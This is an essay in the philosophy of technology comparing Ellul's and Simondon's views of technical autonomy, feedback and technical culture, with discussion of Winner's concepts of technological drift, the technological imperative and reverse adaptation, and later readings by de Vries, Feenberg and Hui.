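Ellul makes a larger concession when he discusses feedback, by which he means changing the process at the source of a fault instead of compensating for its effects. He thinks the technical system lacks feedback because it takes in only data about itself, while much of the harm appears outside technique, in people's lives or in soil and rivers. Computers could record much of the missing information, but they cannot connect themselves to the rest of the system and use that information. This is possible "only through human mediation", which,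 Ellul adds, "runs counter to autonomy and is perfectly unacceptable".

Ellul describes technique as something that can grow without anyone steering it but needs people to correct it. He even says that technical organisation has reached a phase in which people should not interfere but cannot help doing so. Simondon had put people among the machines for much the same reason, though he considered this their proper place rather than an obstacle to the system's working.

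One of Ellul's own examples shows what such a correction might look like. In 1974 a group of biologists around Paul Berg called for a halt to certain experiments in genetic engineering, and in 1975 a conference at Asilomar in California discussed the risks. Following the historian Krzysztof Pomian, Ellul mentions the biologists as scientists who saw the consequences of their work and wanted to stop it, not just find a better use for it. They worked inside the system and changed the process at its source, which is exactly what he means by feedback. But the research soon resumed under safety rules, so Ellul could answer that they had changed its pace without changing its direction.

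### The quarrel over technical culture

If correction depends on people who understand what technique does, education seems the obvious remedy. Simondon had already proposed an educational remedy, and according to *Introduction to Simondon*, he restated it in 1965 in "Culture and Technics", which called for teaching that would bring technology back into culture. But Hottois quotes Ellul as writing in 1987 that a technical culture is "essentially impossible" and that the phrase itself is nonsense. As Hottois reconstructs Ellul's reasoning, technique and science present their solutions as necessary and leave no freedom to choose among possibilities, whereas a real culture consists of symbols and traditions rooted in a particular place and history.

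This objection works best against a culture produced by technique alone, which is not what Simondon proposed. In a passage that Hottois quotes, he says that culture must take in knowledge of how technical ensembles work so that it can regulate human life, but "must remain above all technique". The two men do disagree about whether a culture can be universal. Simondon thought that a technical culture could be, because the laws of science are the same for every community. Ellul thought this universality was a reason to deny that it is a culture at all. Much of this disagreement is about what the word "culture" means, since a school can teach children both how a dam works and the history of the valley it flooded.

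Ellul makes a better objection when he discusses energy policy in *The Technological System*. The scientist R. Lattès had written in *Le Monde* in 1975 that citizens needed the answers to seven questions before they could have a valid opinion on energy. Ellul replies that energy is only one of dozens of such issues, that nobody has time to study them all, and that the leading experts contradict one another. He writes that "the more informed the citizen, the less he can participate." He also points out that a person can know everything about an apparatus without seeing all its effects.

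This is a difficulty for Simondon, whose examples of technical understanding mostly concern only the machine itself. Someone who knows exactly how a reactor works may still not know whether the country should build one. But Ellul goes too far. Disagreement among experts makes a decision harder, but a citizen who can follow the disagreement is surely better placed to decide than one who cannot. Ellul also needs such citizens himself, since he says that the system can be corrected only if people are aware of its major effects.

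Any reply by Simondon to Ellul is hard to find. *Sur la technique* collects nearly all his writings on technique that had not appeared in other volumes, and its index lists Heidegger, Norbert Wiener and Ivan Illich, but not Ellul.

Ellul and Simondon took different ideas from Illich, a critic of industrial society. Ellul cites him to show that a change of rulers does not affect technical growth, and that an aeroplane reproduces a social hierarchy even if workers can afford to fly in it. Simondon adopts Illich's idea, in the 1983 interview, that technical objects should suit people and not enslave them. He agrees that heavy ploughing with tractors was catastrophic in some colonies, but he asks ecologists not to reject technology "mystically" and to learn from scientists which tools do not damage nature. He recommends the ard, a light plough that moves the earth without turning it over, for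 soils that tend to turn as hard as brick.

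## Winner's Autonomous Technology and later comparisons of the two

Langdon Winner published *Autonomous Technology* in 1977, the same year Ellul quoted Simondon in support of his own thesis. Winner discusses Ellul throughout the book, and Ellul's index entry has more than twenty subheadings, but neither the index nor the notes mention Simondon. Language may be part of the reason. The Dutch philosopher Marc de Vries points out in *Gilbert Simondon and the Dual Nature of Technical Artifacts* (2008) that Simondon's book remained little known abroad because it had no English translation. Winner placed Ellul in the debate on technological determinism without Simondon, and other writers compared the two later.

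### Free choice and unstoppable momentum

Winner starts his second chapter with a contradiction he finds in nearly all writing on technological change. The same writers describe a process nobody can stop and insist that people choose every step of it. The economist Clark Kerr wrote of industrial society that "there is no turning back". The political scientist David Apter called modernization a process within which governments must act, yet he thought that being modern meant seeing "life as alternatives, preferences and choices".

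Winner suspects that words ending in "-ization" encourage this. The verb "industrialize" implies that somebody does it, while "industrialization" sounds like a process that runs by itself, as ionization does. But he doesn't think the contradiction is only a matter of grammar, because these scholars really believe the process has a momentum of its own.

Many of them avoid the difficulty by saying that people choose freely within limits that history sets. Ellul instead says that people could take control but have given up trying. Winner turns the dispute into two questions that someone could investigate: whether there are points in technical change at which nobody's will decides the outcome, and whether people's attachment to technical change has worn away their ability to choose against it. He thinks a freedom that could only ever choose "the next step in the logic of technical expansion"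 would be an odd one.

### What Winner accepts and rejects in Ellul

Winner defends Ellul against critics who cite single technologies, and complains that most critics quibble about Ellul's method and avoid his conclusions. But he also thinks Ellul got several important things wrong.

Ellul treats science as only an instrument of technique, a view that Winner says "simply does not wash". Science and technology overlap a good deal, but science is a way of knowing and technology is a kind of practice. Winner also objects that Ellul does not distinguish between what happens in a laboratory and what happens when people apply a discovery.

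An example from later in the chapter shows that a growing stock of inventions doesn't by itself change how people live. The ancient inventor Hero of Alexandria built a simple steam engine and a cart that ran on wooden rails. Together they had the basic elements of a railway, but the engine remained a toy, and theatres used the cart to wheel gods on to the stage. Winner thinks modern societies put inventions to use very quickly, but that is a fact about those societies, which Ellul's self-augmentation cannot explain alone.

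Winner has a more basic objection to writers who think that technology evolves much as living species do. These writers think people merely carry machines from one generation to the next and select among them, as nature selects among animals. The science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke even welcomed the prospect that machines would replace humanity. Winner replies that their conclusion that people hardly matter was "something they had assumed in the first place", because they began with categories that had no place for people who decide things.

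Winner admits that one could say the same of Ellul, who follows Durkheim's method. He answers by looking for people who have felt the necessity Ellul describes. One was J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had directed the laboratory that built the first atomic bombs. In 1954 Oppenheimer told a security hearing that it had been possible to argue against the hydrogen bomb in 1949, when the plans made little technical sense, but that the 1951 programme was "technically so sweet that you could not argue about that".

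This is good evidence that a technical success can silence objections, but weaker evidence that nobody can stop research, because abandoned research leaves few records. Winner concedes this in a note, where he mentions meeting scientists who said they had dropped work they feared might have military uses.

Winner did not apply his objection about evolution to Simondon, but a version of it applies to Simondon's account of causes, though not to his account of invention. Simondon also says that machines evolve, and he compares them with living things. But he includes human agents, since he traces each lineage to an invention and expects engineers to make the later improvements. His starting point does leave out buyers, users and workers. Because he sets use aside from the start, his finding that technical causes outweigh economic ones follows partly from his definitions.

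### Drift

Winner's position lies somewhere between the two languages he started with. He suggests that "technological drift" may be a better name than "determinism" for most of what worries people. Many technologies, each introduced for a narrow purpose, affect one another and everything around them in ways nobody planned.

Winner's best example is the snowmobile, which the anthropologist Pertti Pelto studied among the Skolt Sámi, reindeer herders in northern Finland. In the 1960s a schoolteacher brought one to the Sevettijärvi district for fishing trips. Herders soon bought their own, because the machines let them complete the annual roundup in one operation. They stopped staying close to the animals all winter because they no longer needed to, and the reindeer went wild. The herds also became less fertile, possibly because the chases strained pregnant females. Snowmobiles cost money to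 buy and run, and many families had to sell their animals and give up herding. A highly egalitarian society quickly became unequal.

The herders knew why they wanted the snowmobile when they chose it, but they did not choose the changes that followed. Winner distinguishes a real choice from an adaptive response to conditions that a new technology has already changed. For example, once the reindeer had gone wild, only groups of snowmobiles could round them up, so a family that bought one then was mostly adapting.

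Technological determinism holds that technology develops by its own logic and that societies reorganise themselves around it. The snowmobile case supports the second claim much better than the first. The community reorganised itself painfully around the machine, but the machine came from an outside manufacturer with customers in mind.

Winner adds that unintended consequences are "not not intended", meaning that the people who introduce a technology seldom try to prevent them. Anyone could have foreseen that cities would get noisier, and someone could have set limits. But people expect a new technology to do more than its makers planned. They welcome the extra benefits and accept the harm as a necessary part of progress. Winner calls this "voluntary determinism".

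It also causes trouble for democratic politics, which relies on people organising to defend their interests. They can't organise against a harm they don't yet know about, and by the time they learn of it, they can usually ask only for compensation.

### Requirements that follow a choice

Winner's "technological imperative" is more definite than drift. A technology works only if its surroundings meet certain conditions, so people who have adopted it have to create those conditions. There was a shortage of hearts only after surgeons became able to transplant them. A car requires fuel, repair shops and highways, each of which has requirements of its own. Winner writes that one must provide the means and also "the entire set of means to the means".

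The Guimbal turbine also depends on its surroundings, but Guimbal himself planned for the water, which was already flowing. No inventor planned everything that cars require, and many people who were not inventors had to build and pay for it.

The necessity here is conditional. A country must build power stations if it wants to use electricity for most things. Winner knows this, but observes that people soon forget the condition. Once they rely on electricity for heating and cooking, they think anyone who questions the next power station must be malicious or mad. This seems to me the most useful of his ideas for judging Ellul, because it explains how a series of choices can come to feel unavoidable.

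### When means reshape ends

Winner's third idea is "reverse adaptation", in which people adjust their ends to suit the means they have. It begins with large technical systems whose parts depend on one another. Such a system is vulnerable to anything it does not control, so its managers plan ahead and try to influence suppliers, markets and regulators. Eventually the public's own goals become another source of uncertainty, and the managers try to influence those too.

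Winner's example is NASA, the American space agency. After completing its assigned task of landing people on the moon, NASA proposed a space shuttle, flights to other planets and colonies in space. Winner thinks every proposal rested on the same argument, that the country should not break up such a fine team of people and equipment. He paraphrases it as "Give the system something to do. Anything."

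Winner hypothesises that if a society considers a system important, and the system needs a new purpose to survive, the society will support that purpose whatever its value. The record is mixed. NASA got its shuttle, but in 1971 Congress stopped funding the American supersonic airliner, which Winner lists as a similar case. Any large organisation also looks for new work when its old work runs out, whether or not it uses advanced technology. Technology mainly adds a reason to avoid wasting specialised equipment and skills.

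Reverse adaptation also differs from drift in that it depends on people's values. Winner says that people come to prize efficiency and speed for their own sake, even when reading for pleasure. Drift could occur in a society that cared nothing for efficiency, if people kept adopting new things without looking far ahead. *In and Out of Control* makes this distinction. If it holds, Winner's evidence for drift cannot also count as evidence that people have come to prize efficiency for its own sake.

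Winner's remedy is an experiment he calls epistemological Luddism, after the English workers who broke machines in the early nineteenth century. He suggests that people disconnect a technology for a while, or leave a failing one unrepaired, to find out how they depend on it and whether they want to continue. Like Simondon's technical culture, this is a way of learning about machines, but Simondon mostly wanted people to learn how machines work, while Winner wants them to examine the human relationships that have formed around a car or a telephone. He admits that the first result would probably be chaos, and few people would probably agree to try the experiment with an essential service such as a hospital's electricity.

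### De Vries on Simondon as Ellul's opponent

De Vries contrasts Simondon with Ellul and the German philosopher Martin Heidegger, who both published works in 1954 that stressed the harm technology does to society and culture. Simondon said his main purpose was to show that culture and technical objects are not in conflict. Simondon mentions neither man, but de Vries thinks the introduction to his book can be read as a response to them. This reading is possible, though the introduction also criticises people who worship machines, which Ellul did not do.

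The contrast between Simondon and Ellul is stronger on method. De Vries links Simondon with a later movement of philosophers who distrust sweeping statements about technology and prefer to examine particular artifacts closely. Ellul's claims about technique as a whole are the kind of statement these philosophers want to test.

However, de Vries also finds too much speculation and too little argument in Simondon. Simondon says, for instance, that greenhouse plants have become less integrated than wild ones, because they can no longer survive the cold and some cannot bear fruit. De Vries suspects that Simondon reached such views before looking at the evidence. If so, Simondon generalised too quickly despite his close attention to machines, a fault that critics also find in Ellul.

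De Vries then compares Simondon with a research programme at Delft, which describes every artifact both by its physical make-up and by what people mean it to do. Neither description is enough alone, because many tools can turn a screw and a screwdriver can also open a tin. He believes Simondon had already seen the need for both, and cites Simondon's criticism of people who regard machines either as assembled matter or as having intentions.

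This looks like a misreading, because Simondon was referring to the intentions of the imaginary robot, not those of designers or users. The Delft view creates a difficulty for both men, because if human purposes are part of what makes something a screwdriver, a theory of technical development that sets purposes aside leaves out half of its subject.

### Feenberg on concretization and social choice

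Andrew Feenberg makes a similar point in *Simondon and Constructivism*, a 2014 symposium by de Vries, Feenberg and colleagues. Constructivists hold that technical logic alone cannot explain a machine's design. Several designs would usually work, and people choose among them for social reasons. Feenberg says Simondon often seems to deny this, as if there were only one path of concretization at each stage. Simondon does this by treating society as external to technology proper, even as a "parasite" on it.

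But Feenberg also finds passages that suggest the opposite. In one, Simondon writes of a "social filter" that lets some developments through. This could mean that society can only accept or refuse a single path, or that it selects among several. In a 1965 course, Simondon says that an invented object can bring together information about people's needs, desires and expectations. Feenberg concludes that Simondon objected only to tying an invention to a single purpose, and that his view of development was in this respect essentially constructivist.

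The two remedies for the tetrode's fault support Feenberg, but Simondon ranked one above the other. The course also came seven years after the book, so he may have changed his mind.

If Feenberg's reading is right, concretization is an argument against determinism. Determinists tend to assume, as the British mill owners did in 1844, that social demands make machines worse. But the cooling fins on Simondon's engine meet two technical demands at once, and a part can also meet a technical demand and a social one. Suppose a factory's neighbours want less noise and its owner wants lower fuel bills. An engineer may find a change to the engine that achieves both, though such a change won't necessarily exist. If the engineer finds one, the neighbours' demand has helped to improve the machine.

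### Opponents or a line of descent

In 2013 the philosopher of technology Yuk Hui, unlike de Vries, read Ellul's technological system as a continuation of Simondon's work. This reading has some support beyond the fact that Ellul quoted Simondon, because Simondon had explained before Ellul how single machines lead to larger systems. De Vries illustrates Simondon's account with the steam engine, which became part of the locomotive and then of a whole transport system. Within that system, the electric motor replaced the steam engine and became the start of another system.

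The continuity between Simondon and Ellul has limits. In Simondon's account, a system can produce a new component that eventually replaces it, whereas Ellul's system absorbs each new component and keeps growing. Any attempt to trace Ellul's view to Simondon has to explain this difference, which most likely comes from Ellul's own 1954 book, written before Simondon had published his.

De Vries and Hui disagree partly because they use different books. De Vries compares Ellul's 1954 book with the introduction in which Simondon defends machines against their critics. The two men look like opponents there, and also in Hottois's discussion of technical culture. Hui starts from the system that Ellul described in 1977, after Ellul had read Simondon on how machines evolve. Elwell's account encourages reading Ellul mainly as a critic of organisation and propaganda, and readers who do so have less reason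 to bring in Simondon. Winner's examples, such as the space agency and school examinations, are also mostly about organisations.
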